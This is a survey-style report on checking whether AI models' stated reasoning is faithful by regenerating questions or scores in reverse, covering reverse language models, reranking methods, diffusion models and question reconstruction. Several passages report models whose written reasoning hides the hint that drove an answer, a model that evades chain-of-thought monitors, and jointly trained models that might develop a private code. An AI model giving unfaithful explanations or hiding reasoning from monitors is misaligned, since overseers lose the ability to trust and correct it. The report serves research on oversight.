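# Cross-checking AI explanations by regenerating them in reverse

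## What it means to generate an explanation in reverse

Cross-checking an explanation in reverse is a proposed way to test the reasons an AI system gives for its answers. The system first works from a question to reasons to an answer. Then the same system, or another one, works backward from the answer or the reasons, and someone compares the two results. The proposal responds to the known problem that a language model can give reasons that played no part in producing its answer.

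A language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text x with tokens x₁ to x_T, where the bar reads "given":

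P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

As an example with invented numbers, if one text in 1,000 opens with "seven" and "days" follows it one time in ten, the two-token text "seven days" has a probability of 0.0001.

A model can answer a question straight away, or it can write out some working first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues illustrate it in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* with a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter and told to think step by step, a typical model writes down the Pythagorean theorem, works out that the third side is 13 cm, and adds up the sides to get 30 cm. Once the model has written "13", it uses that number as part of the text from which it computes the next token, so the working can affect the answer.

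Whether a model's written working reflects how it reached its answer depends on the model and the task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of model. An ordinary model that writes its working because a user asked for it is under the same pressure to look helpful as in anything else it writes. A reasoning model has been trained with rewards for correct final answers, and its working has mostly been free to take whatever form helps to reach them. The paper also notes that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to write a token. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the written text at some point, but a short one doesn't have to, so its written working may play no part in reaching the answer.

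### Faithful and plausible

In this report, a model's stated reasons are the explanation or working it writes before or after its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful reasons, a distinction most later work relies on. Stated reasons are plausible if they convince a reader, and faithful if they accurately reflect the process that produced the answer.

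Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model's explanation apparently didn't match how it reached its answer. Researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4, inventing some arithmetic to get there from a cosine of 0.8. The derivation never mentioned the hint, but an analysis of the model's internals indicated that the hint had produced the answer and that the written steps had little causal effect on it.

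Li's *Introspective Interpretability* describes a medical case in which a model tends to go along with whatever diagnosis the user suggests, even when the clinical evidence points elsewhere. A faithful explanation would be something like "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer." A list of symptoms that fit the diagnosis would be more reassuring, but it would be a less accurate account of why the model gave that diagnosis.

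Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst explanations may be those that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They conclude that people cannot test faithfulness by rating explanations, because such ratings measure plausibility. A reader who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need an explanation. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard, and the useful question is whether the reasons are faithful enough for the purpose.

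Barez and colleagues also require faithful reasons to be correct, but the narrower sense, without that requirement, seems more useful for checking a model. A model that multiplies by the wrong number and shows that it did so has given faithful reasons for a wrong answer, and an auditor would want to see those reasons.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied Jacovi and Goldberg's definition to chain of thought. Their summary, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, says that overseeing a model through its written reasoning will fail if that reasoning is unfaithful, and that nobody had a ground truth to measure faithfulness against. People still rely on this reasoning. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought present it as a way to interpret the model.

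AI developers now also use automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, recommended this practice in 2025 but warned that it was fragile. Later findings support that warning. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that when a hint swayed an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the model did not mention the hint about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade monitors. Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and it saw no sign of reasoning hidden in code, but it concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

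### Four operations that share a name

Regenerating an explanation in reverse is one candidate for such a method. Unfortunately "reverse" refers to at least four different operations in this literature, and a result about one of them may tell you nothing about another. A small problem helps to keep them apart:

- Question: a cat eats 3 eggs a day; how many does it eat in a week?
- Reasons: there are 7 days in a week, and 3 × 7 = 21.
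- Answer: 21.

The forward direction goes from the question to the reasons to the answer. The backward direction goes from the answer to the reasons, or from the reasons to the question. A backward model is any model, or any use of a model, that generates or scores text in the backward direction.

**Predicting tokens in reverse order.** A reverse language model predicts each token from the tokens that follow it. On the egg problem it would start with the final "21", then produce "=", then "7", "×" and "3", and so on up to the first word of the question. The formula for the probability of a text has a mirror image:

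P(x) = P(x_T) × P(x_T₋₁ | x_T) × … × P(x₁ | x₂, …, x_T)

In the invented example, if 2 texts in 1,000 end in "days", and "seven" comes before it 5 times in 100, the product is again 0.0001, because both orders describe the same text. Real models only approximate these probabilities, so a forward model and a reverse one can disagree. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one of each on the same data in *LEDOM*, and the two do disagree. Reversing the tokens works as well on a recipe as on an explanation, because it doesn't depend on the text containing reasons.

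**Writing reasons when the answer is given.** The model starts with both the question and the answer, "21", and writes the lines in between. The words still come out in their normal order. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) uses a model of this kind, which takes a candidate answer and generates premises that would imply it, before a separate verifier runs.

The risk is easy to see when the model is given a wrong answer. Given "24", it might write that the cat eats 3 eggs a day and 3 × 8 = 24. This supports the answer but doesn't explain where it came from. The trigonometry case looks very much like the same process. The derivation came before the answer on the page, as in any chain of thought, but the hint had already fixed the answer, so the order of the text doesn't show which was settled first.

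The question is now hidden. The backward model reads "3 eggs every day, 7 days in a week, 3 × 7 = 21" and has to write the question that these lines answer. The question it writes is called a reconstruction. The example comes from Yin and colleagues, whose reverse language model produced a question asking how many eggs a cat eats in a week if it eats 3 a day. An ordinary language model can also do this if a user asks it for the missing question.

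With the faulty working, 3 × 8 = 24, the reconstructed question would probably be about eight days. The original question was about a week, so the mismatch would reveal the error.

A good reconstruction rarely matches the original question word for word. In the demonstration, the reconstruction added an owner called Alyssa for the cat. One can compare the meanings of the two questions, or skip generating a reconstruction and measure the probability that the backward model assigns to the original question, given the reasons. Terse reasons can also fail the test without being unfaithful, because they may fit many questions. For example, "3 × 7 = 21" fits a question about eggs, wages or the area of a carpet.

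While a model processes text, it represents its internal state as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe such a list in words and another to recover the list from the description. The closer the recovered numbers are to the originals, the better the score.

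This operation starts from a model's activations rather than a question or an answer, so the egg problem cannot go through it as it stands. One would first have to stop the model at some token, say the "7", and copy out its activations. A second model then produces the description from those activations, so the description is not something the first model wrote while solving the problem. That puts it closer to what faithfulness is about, but it can still be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account of the same work for general readers, includes a description that refers to a phrase about a white jacket that the text did not contain.

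### The check and its two open questions

A forward model generates reasons and an answer, a backward model then works from that output, and disagreement between the two counts as a warning. If the stated reasons omit or distort something the answer depended on, the backward model should do poorly with them. Some versions also train the two models together, with an agreement term in the training objective that penalises differences between them.

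The two directions can agree even when the stated reasons played no part in producing the answer. Suppose the prompt for the egg problem also contains the remark "my teacher says it's 21". The model copies the 21 and writes correct working before it, because correct working is likely to precede a correct answer. The backward model then rebuilds the question perfectly from that working, so the two directions agree.

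If the backward model had to rebuild the whole prompt, it would lose points for every missing detail, whether or not that detail influenced the answer. It would lose points for missing the teacher's remark, and also for missing the cat's name, if the prompt gave one, even though the name would not have influenced the answer.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. Even full consistency between the steps in a chain cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards. The paper's stronger test is to change the middle step so that it no longer fits the question, then see whether the answer follows the change. In the egg problem, one would replace the 7 in the working with an 8. If the model now answers 24, it was using the working. If it still answers 21, it was getting the number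 from somewhere else. A reverse check makes no such change, so agreement alone cannot show whether the model used the working.

The same worry applies to descriptions of internal states. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions of activations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers that read the activations directly were better at sorting them into categories.

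How much the reverse check adds depends on whether the two directions make independent errors. Two checks that each miss one error in ten, independently of each other, will together miss one in a hundred. If they always miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing. Errors that fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors, and a model that checks its own work seems likely to make them. For example, a model that treats a week as five working days might write 3 × 5 = 15 for a question about three weeks. In reverse, the same model reads five days as a week and reconstructs the original question, so the check misses the mistake. A model that counted seven days in a week would have written a question about five days, and the mismatch would have exposed the mistake.

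Training the two directions together adds another danger. Because the agreement term rewards any successful reconstruction, the two models might develop a private code, in which wording that means nothing to a human reader carries information from one model to the other. For instance, an explanation might open with "Well" whenever the question is about weeks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines this problem in descriptions of activations by scoring each description with both the reconstructor trained alongside its writer and an independent one. A description that depends on a private code should score lower with the independent reconstructor. This check would not necessarily help with the five-day week, because two separately trained models may well have learned the same wrong fact from the same sources.

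## Models that generate or score text backwards

A toy language shows why the forward and reverse formulas give a text the same probability. Suppose people only ever write three-word texts in it, and a collection of 100 texts contains the following:

| Text | Number of copies |
|---|---|
| cats eat eggs | 12 |
| cats eat fish | 18 |
| cats steal eggs | 10 |
| farmers eat eggs | 8 |
| farmers sell eggs | 30 |
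| farmers sell fish | 22 |

In the forward direction, 40 of the 100 texts start with "cats", 30 of those 40 continue with "eat", and 12 of those 30 end with "eggs":

P(cats eat eggs) = 40/100 × 30/40 × 12/30 = 0.12

In reverse order, 60 of the 100 texts end with "eggs", 20 of those 60 have "eat" in the middle, and 12 of those 20 start with "cats":

P(cats eat eggs) = 60/100 × 20/60 × 12/20 = 0.12

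The 40 and the 30 cancel in the first product, the 60 and the 20 cancel in the second, and both products equal 12/100. The same cancellation happens for a text of any length.

The individual steps differ, though. "Eat" has a probability of three quarters after "cats" but only one third before "eggs". Real models can therefore make different mistakes in each direction, which is one way a backward model can help a forward one. It can also supply a different quantity, such as the probability of the question given the answer instead of the answer given the question.

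### LEDOM and Reverse Reward

Yin and colleagues trained LEDOM, a reverse language model, in two sizes, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both learned from 435 billion tokens, of which 284 billion were general text, 103 billion mathematics and 48 billion program code. For each size, the team also trained a forward model with the same architecture, tokens and data, so each pair differs only in reading order. The reverse models learned more slowly and predicted their training text less well than the forward models, although the best possible score is the same in both orders.

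On its own, LEDOM solves problems poorly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the larger LEDOM got 1.7% right, compared with 16.8% for the larger forward model. LEDOM had to write its working from the last word to the first. It also did badly at writing programs (1.2% against 13.4%), but came closer to the forward model at choosing a sensible continuation for a text (62.4% against 67.1%).

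A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to tell whether a solution fits it. Yin and colleagues' method, Reverse Reward, relies on this. They first trained LEDOM further on 100,000 mathematics examples. The method then works as follows:

1. A forward model that specialises in mathematics reads a question x and samples several candidate solutions y.
2. LEDOM reads each candidate from its last token to its first, and then computes a probability for every token of the question, again from last to first. The product of these is P(x | y), the probability of the question given the solution. LEDOM doesn't write a reconstruction here.
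3. A program combines the two directions into one score, in which λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the backward model:

R(x, y) = P_forward(y | x)^(1−λ) × P_backward(x | y)^λ

4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the answer.

One of the paper's worked examples shows the kind of error this can catch. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over from the beginning. The correct total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. The candidate that the forward model ranked highest assumed that the download resumed where it had stopped, added a second restart that isn't in the question, and got 140 minutes. Reverse Reward picked a candidate that downloaded the whole file again and got 160. Someone who saw only the 140-minute solution would have little reason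 to guess that the question said "from the beginning", so it makes sense that the real question has a low probability given that solution.

Bayes' theorem helps to explain what the combined score rewards. The theorem states that P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y), where P(y) is the probability of the solution when there is no question in front of it. If both models were exact, one could put this into the formula for R and take logarithms:

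log R(x, y) = log P(y | x) − λ log P(y) + λ log P(x)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change the ranking. The middle term penalizes solutions that would be likely whatever the question was. In an invented example with λ = 0.5, a vague solution has a probability of 0.02 given the question and 0.01 without it, while a specific solution has a probability of 0.01 given the question and 0.0001 without it. The vague solution would rank first on the forward model's probability alone. The combined score in effect divides the first probability by the square root of the second, which gives 0.2 for the vague solution and 1 for the specific one.

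Yin and colleagues call this noisy-channel scoring, after Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a receiver picks the message that best accounts for a garbled signal. The name is a little loose, because the classic method multiplies P(x | y) by P(y), which favours common messages, whereas Reverse Reward replaces P(y) with P(y | x) and penalises common solutions. Neither formula includes a term for correctness, so Reverse Reward favours a wrong solution that is specific to the question as much as a right one that is equally specific.

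The paper also offers a proof that the method penalises made-up reasoning. Its Proposition 1 compares a correct solution y* with a hallucinated one, y′, and makes two assumptions:

- The forward model gives both about the same probability: P_forward(y* | x) ≈ P_forward(y′ | x).
- The backward model finds the question less probable given the hallucinated solution: P_backward(x | y′) < P_backward(x | y*). Yin and colleagues call this posterior degradation.

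Because the forward terms roughly cancel, the second assumption implies that R(x, y*) > R(x, y′) for any λ above 0.

The proposition proves very little because it assumes the main point in question, that wrong solutions make the question harder to recover. Its first assumption is also slightly too weak, because a small forward advantage for y′ could outweigh a small backward advantage for y*. The direct evidence for posterior degradation is the case of Carla's download, and the rest of the support is indirect and comes from accuracy on tests.

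Two of those tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, use problems from American school mathematics competitions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Greedy" means the forward model always takes the most probable next token, and "random pick" means choosing one of several sampled solutions at random.

| Forward model | Method | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Greedy | 10.0 | 12.5 |
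| | Random pick | 9.0 | 18.6 |
| | Reverse Reward | 13.3 | 27.5 |
| QwenMath | Greedy | 16.7 | 55.0 |
| | Random pick | 11.3 | 48.3 |
| | Reverse Reward | 23.3 | 57.5 |
| OpenMath2 | Greedy | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| | Random pick | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| | Reverse Reward | 16.7 | 40.0 |

The headline gains over greedy decoding are 6.6 points for QwenMath on AIME and 15 points for DeepSeekMath on AMC. AIME has 30 problems a year, so QwenMath went from solving five problems to seven. Picking an answer at random gained DeepSeekMath six points on AMC, so the backward score accounts for about nine of the 15. On two larger tests, the gains over greedy decoding were between 0.5 and 2.8 points.

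Yin and colleagues omitted the most important comparison, ranking the candidates by forward probability alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a backward model. They did not compare their method with trained verifiers either, which they acknowledge. The paper also reports the number of candidates inconsistently, as 64 in the main results and 4 in the appendix on settings.

A second version of the method scores partial solutions after every step and drops the weaker ones. With OpenMath2, it raised the AMC score to 42.5% but cut the AIME score to 6.7%, below greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues think it discards partly correct solutions too early when a derivation is long.

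These figures count correct final answers and do not measure whether the stated reasons were faithful. The backward score depends only on the text of the question and the solution, so it cannot show how the model found the answer.

### Reversing the tokens or only the prompt

Reverse Reward extends an idea that Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*. Their Time Reversed Language Models, or TRLMs, also score a question given an answer, and they come in several variants that separate two things one could mean by running a model backwards:

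- TRLM-Fo is an ordinary forward model with a reversed prompt. It reads the answer and then a request for a question that would lead to it.
- TRLM-Ba learned from scratch on reversed tokens, as LEDOM did.
- TRLM-FoBa learned on both token orders and can work in either, which makes it a bidirectional model.

In the egg problem from earlier, TRLM-Fo would read "3 × 7 = 21" in the normal order and then score the question from its first word to its last. TRLM-Ba would read "21", "=", "7" and so on, then score the question from "week" back to its first word. Both estimate P(question | answer). If the models were exact, the two estimates would be equal, so if one works better in practice, the difference comes from what each model learned in training.

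The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions typical of those people ask a chat assistant. Google's Gemini-Pro-1.0 wrote 16 answers to each question, a scoring model picked one, and GPT-4 compared that answer with one of its own. The win rates here are corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Single, unselected answers from Gemini won 24.4% of the time. Picking the answer that an ordinary forward model rated most probable given the question brought no improvement, with a rate of 24.3%. TRLM-Fo reached 29.2% and TRLM-Ba 32.4%, with TRLM-FoBa in between. Selecting by Gemini's own forward scores gave 27.1%.

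Unlike the LEDOM experiments, this comparison included a forward scorer with the same training data and model family as the backward models, the TRLMs. Its win rate was five to eight points lower than theirs. Of the eight points between the forward scorer and TRLM-Ba, about five came from reversing the prompt and about three from reversing the tokens. The three-point gain is less certain because it shrinks to 1.7 without the correction for length, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

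Yerram and colleagues also explain why forward scores add so little. In their idealised analysis, a model that learns to prefer its own most probable answers ends up with probabilities proportional to

P(answer | question)^(1+α)

where α depends on how far the new model may move from the old one. This only exaggerates preferences that the model already had. A backward score leads to

P(answer | question) × P(question | answer)^α

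which can move a different answer to the top.

The same paper has two tests in which the direction of scoring greatly affects the results. In one, a model has to find the sentences in a news article that support a given summary. When TRLM-Ba scored the summary given each candidate sentence, the sentences it chose reached 53 on a similarity measure that runs to 100. A forward model that scored the sentences given the summary reached 9. A model trained on reversed tokens reached 8 when it scored in the same direction as the forward model, so token order does not explain the gap. One possible reason, based on Bayes' theorem, is that a candidate sentence's score depends on how common the sentence is as well as how well it fits the summary. Scoring the summary avoids this because the scored text is the same for every candidate. In the other test, finding medical documents for a query, TRLM-Fo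 scored 48.1, TRLM-Ba 43.2 and the forward scorer 3.9.

None of this tests faithfulness. A win on AlpacaEval means that GPT-4 preferred the answer, which is much closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

Yerram and colleagues also used their models to write questions as a defence against jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests so that a safety filter lets them through. The backward model reads the response and writes several questions that could have led to it, and the system blocks the response if the filter rejects enough of them. At one setting, TRLM-Ba caught 8 of 11 harmful questions that the filter had missed, and about a third of a set of published jailbreaks, with almost no false alarms. The method works when the reconstructed questions leave out the disguise. This is a problem for checking stated reasons, because the reconstruction could leave out a hint in the prompt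 in the same way.

Other papers use reverse models to search for inputs that produce a given output. They include *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* (Pfau, Infanger and colleagues) and *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026).

### Judging the steps from last to first

A mistake in a long solution may become visible only further down. Reverse Reward gives a finished solution a single number, so it doesn't say where the mistake is. A process reward model scores every step, but it normally reads the steps in order, so its score for step 2 cannot take account of trouble in step 4. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, add a second reading that starts from the end. For step s_t of a solution to question q, the two scores are:

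forward: f(s_t | q, earlier steps)

backward: f(s_t | q, later steps)

The same model f computes both. Only the order of the steps changes, and the words inside each step stay in their normal order. A small extra network looks at both readings and chooses a weight σ_t between 0 and 1, and the final score for the step is

σ_t × forward + (1 − σ_t) × backward

The method gives the whole solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, since one fatal error invalidates it. Unlike Reverse Reward, the method needs labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 398,000 solutions with a label for each step.

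They then had it choose among up to 128 candidate solutions per problem, in 54 combinations of test, base model, training objective and source of candidates. It beat the forward-only version in all 54, with an average relative accuracy gain of 10.6%. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, the average relative gain over 12 settings was 37.7%. This overstates the improvement because it is an average of ratios, and a few very low starting scores push it up, such as one that rose from 13.3 to 32.9. The average score rose from 24.6 to 30.2, a gain of 23%.

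Scoring a solution in both directions takes twice the computation of scoring it in one, and a second reading might help whatever its direction. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained two forward models separately and averaged their scores, and did the same with two backward models. Their bidirectional method beat both pairs in all 12 settings, in one of them with 56.3% against 50.3% and 51.7%. That method used a learned weight, which the pairs lacked. A plain average of the two directions is a fairer comparison, and it still beat both pairs in 11 of the 12 settings. So a change of order seems to add something that a second reading in the same order does not, at least in mathematics, the only field they tested. The forward reading made fewer errors on late steps, and the backward reading made fewer on early ones.

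One of their examples resembles the kind of reasoning a faithfulness check should catch. A solver has to find a formula for the sequence that starts with 1 and in which each term is twice the previous one plus 1. It correctly lists 3, 7 and 15 as the next terms, then guesses the formula 2n − 1, which would give 3, 5 and 7. Two steps later it "proves" the guess by induction, using a false line of algebra that gives the result the proof needs. Every step scored 0.99 or more in the forward reading, but in the backward reading the guess scored 0.29, the false algebra 0.00 and the conclusion 0.08. According to Zhang and colleagues, the backward reading could compare the final formula directly with the question, without first going through the smooth derivation.

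The false algebra looks like a rationalisation, but the backward reading caught it because it was wrong. The model learned from labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect, so if a solver guesses the right formula and then writes a valid proof to justify it, the proof should get full marks in both directions.

### Filling in text in any order

Some models generate text in no fixed order. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, which researchers call a canvas. It predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and repeats this until it has filled the canvas. Because it can use text on both sides of a blank, it can fill in the answer first and then the reasons, even when the reasons appear above the answer.

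Such a model can easily generate reasons for a known answer. A user fixes the question and the answer, leaves the space between them blank, and lets the model fill it in. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on reasons generated this way raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 14.9%, about as much as fine-tuning on reasons written by people (13.4%). The infilled reasons improved accuracy even though they cannot record how anyone found the answer, which was given from the start. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the reasons used for training were faithful.

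Diffusion models can also fix the answer first without being prompted to. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tracked when each token became permanent. On a set of competition problems, with room for 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before most of the reasoning above it in 73.9% of responses. With short output lengths, it and a related model generated 77 to 84% of their reasoning after the answer. These models condition on permanent tokens when they fill in the rest, so the answer was already available to them as they generated that reasoning. On GSM8K, the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5%.

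Yeom and colleagues tested whether this early commitment hurts accuracy. They turned grade-school problems into multiple-choice questions, reserved one position for the answer letter, and blocked that position until halfway through generation. As a control, they blocked a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at about the same time. LLaDA-8B got 90.0% right with the answer blocked and 87.5% with the reasoning token blocked. For Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from an ordinary forward model, the figures were 69.7% and 55.8%. On some questions, the answer therefore did depend on how much reasoning was in place before it. Because this experiment is an intervention, it comes closer to testing faithfulness than any of the scoring methods do. However, Yeom and colleagues note that the log records when a token became permanent, and the network may have settled on it internally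 at some other time.

A model can also print its answer before its reasoning but settle on the answer later. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to print the answer first and the reasoning second. This cut the accuracy of Qwen, a forward model, on GSM8K by about 67% relative to the usual order, because Qwen had to commit to an answer before writing any working. LLaDA's accuracy fell by only about 4%, and Dream's by 46%. On arithmetic puzzles that Yu and colleagues designed, LLaDA fixed the answer to a simple sum after about 10 of 256 steps, but fixed the answer to the hardest formulas after about 203, when most of the other text was already in place. Even so, it got only one of those hardest puzzles right.

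LLaDA first fixes the tokens it is most confident about, so an answer that looks easy goes in early. The order of the text on the page is therefore a poor guide to the order in which LLaDA generated it, whether the user asks for the text forwards or backwards.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma can also replace tokens it has already placed. It is adapted from the forward model Gemma 4 and starts from random tokens, which it revises in steps, usually 12 to 16 and at most 48 in the tests. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the remaining candidate tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can still follow the model's reasoning.

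Engels and colleagues mainly measure opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through a state that people can read. If nobody can read the model's vectors, its depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4. If people can read them, it is only 1.1 times. To test which figure is more accurate, they reduced each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did just as well on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Over 85% of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text: the right word, a nearby word or one with a similar meaning. That supports the lower figure, though the other tokens could still carry information that people cannot read.

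They also tested how well an automated monitor could work out facts about a model's behaviour from its written output, and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long responses as many canvases, one after another in the normal order.

Two of their cases show how misleading the finished text from a single canvas can be. In the first, they asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 the model's leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. Someone who saw only the final text would probably mistake the reasoning for a justification added afterwards. In the second case, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" for any 3 in the units place. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate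 the next terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final response was missing a token that the calculation had needed.

An auditor who has the intermediate canvases can see both of these things without a reverse check, but the canvases don't show the order of tokens committed in the same step. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) found that DiffusionGemma commits about 13 to 26 tokens at a time. On some tasks, up to 72% of token pairs were committed in the same step. The order in which it committed tokens also varied with the task, and for structured data it had almost no relation to the order on the page.

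In principle, a diffusion language model could run the whole check by itself, filling in a blanked-out question from the response. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains why current models struggle with this. Pre-training can put the blanks anywhere, including in the question, but the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant leaves it unable to fill in prompts. To rebuild questions reliably, a model has to practise on examples where the question is missing.

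## Rebuilding the question from the stated reasons

In 2023, two groups of researchers checked solutions to school mathematics problems by prompting ordinary forward models to work backward. One method, RCoT, rebuilds the whole problem from the written solution. The other, FOBAR, hides a number in the problem and has the model try to recover it from the answer.

A teacher buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 8, so she has 3 × 12 − 8 = 28 pens left. Suppose a model misreads 12 as 10 and writes that 3 boxes of 10 pens make 30, and that 30 − 8 = 22.

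With RCoT, the model reads only this solution and writes the problem it seems to answer. The reconstructed problem has 10 pens in a box, but the original has 12. With FOBAR, the model reads the original problem with x in place of 12, and the answer 22. It solves 3x − 8 = 22 and gets 10, which also doesn't match the original 12. Both checks expose the misreading, but they use different evidence, and each misses errors the other would catch.

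### Comparing two versions of a problem

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, aimed their method at three kinds of misreading: overlooking a condition, inventing one, and answering a different question from the one in the problem. The same model carries out every step:

1. It reads its own solution, without the original problem, and writes a reconstruction.
2. It splits the original and the reconstruction into lists of conditions, leaving out any that don't matter to the calculation.
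3. It takes each condition in turn and decides whether it follows from the other list. It also decides whether the two versions ask for the same thing.
4. If it finds a mismatch, it receives a description of the mismatch and revises its solution. Otherwise the solution stands.

For the pens, the comparison would mark "12 in a box" as overlooked and "10 in a box" as invented. Xue and colleagues give a very similar real case, in which Lana puts 72 nickels in stacks of 8. ChatGPT divided by 5, perhaps because a nickel is worth five cents, and answered 14 stacks. Its reconstruction of the question had stacks of 5, and after the feedback it gave the right answer, 9.

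Step 3 needs to compare the problems one condition at a time. In another problem, Rebecca has 9 eggs, 99 bananas and 27 marbles, and wants to put the eggs into groups of 3. The reconstructed problem put all the items into groups of 3. ChatGPT found no important difference when it compared the two problems as wholes, but it detected the change when it compared them condition by condition. On GSM8K, comparing whole problems lowered accuracy to 74.2%, from 79.0% without any check.

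The full method improved on a single step-by-step solution on all seven data sets. Date consists of calendar questions and the other six of mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Data set | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with RCoT | LLaMA-13B-Chat | LLaMA with RCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0 | 82.0 | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| AQuA | 51.3 | 55.5 | 27.2 | 31.9 |
| AddSub | 85.2 | 87.1 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
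| Date | 66.7 | 71.7 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| SingleEq | 90.3 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 63.5 |
| ASDiv | 84.3 | 86.0 | 52.2 | 53.0 |
| SVAMP | 76.7 | 79.6 | 38.6 | 41.1 |

Both models are old now, so the sizes of these gains are mainly of historical interest. The gains also look smaller when RCoT is compared with self-consistency, a simple alternative in which a model solves each problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. Self-consistency with 30 solutions per problem averaged 83.5% across the seven sets, while RCoT with three attempts per problem averaged 84.5% using about the same number of tokens.

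The most informative result comes from 100 problems that ChatGPT got wrong. Xue and colleagues sorted the errors by hand and found 45 misreadings, of which RCoT identified 26. RCoT identified none of the other 55 errors, which included slips in arithmetic and logic. If the model reads the pens problem correctly but writes 36 − 8 = 26, for example, the reconstruction will still match the original. A match is therefore some evidence that the model read the problem correctly, but not that its solution is sound.

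Finding a mismatch doesn't guarantee a repair either. In one problem, a series has 11 books and 17 films, and someone has read 7 of the books and watched 21 films. The question is how many more films than books the person has finished, and the answer is 14. ChatGPT treated some viewings as repeats and answered 10. RCoT flagged an unhelpful condition about how many books and films the person owned, and ChatGPT answered 10 again. It reached 14 only after a human pointed out that the series totals were irrelevant.

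ChatGPT scored 94.6% on GSM8K with feedback written by people. Part of that advantage came from people knowing which solutions were wrong, since ChatGPT scored 86.3% when they told it only that. Their explanations of the mistakes added the remaining eight points.

A reconstruction can also match the original problem because the solution repeats it. Xue and colleagues describe a problem about a truck carrying boxes that weigh 15 pounds each. ChatGPT assumed an extra pound for packaging and calculated with 16, but its solution also mentioned the 15. A backward model could use that 15 to rebuild the problem correctly, even though the calculation didn't use it. The same would happen if the solution to the pens problem opened with "3 boxes of 12 pens" and then multiplied 3 by 10. The more of the question a solution repeats, the less a good reconstruction depends on the working.

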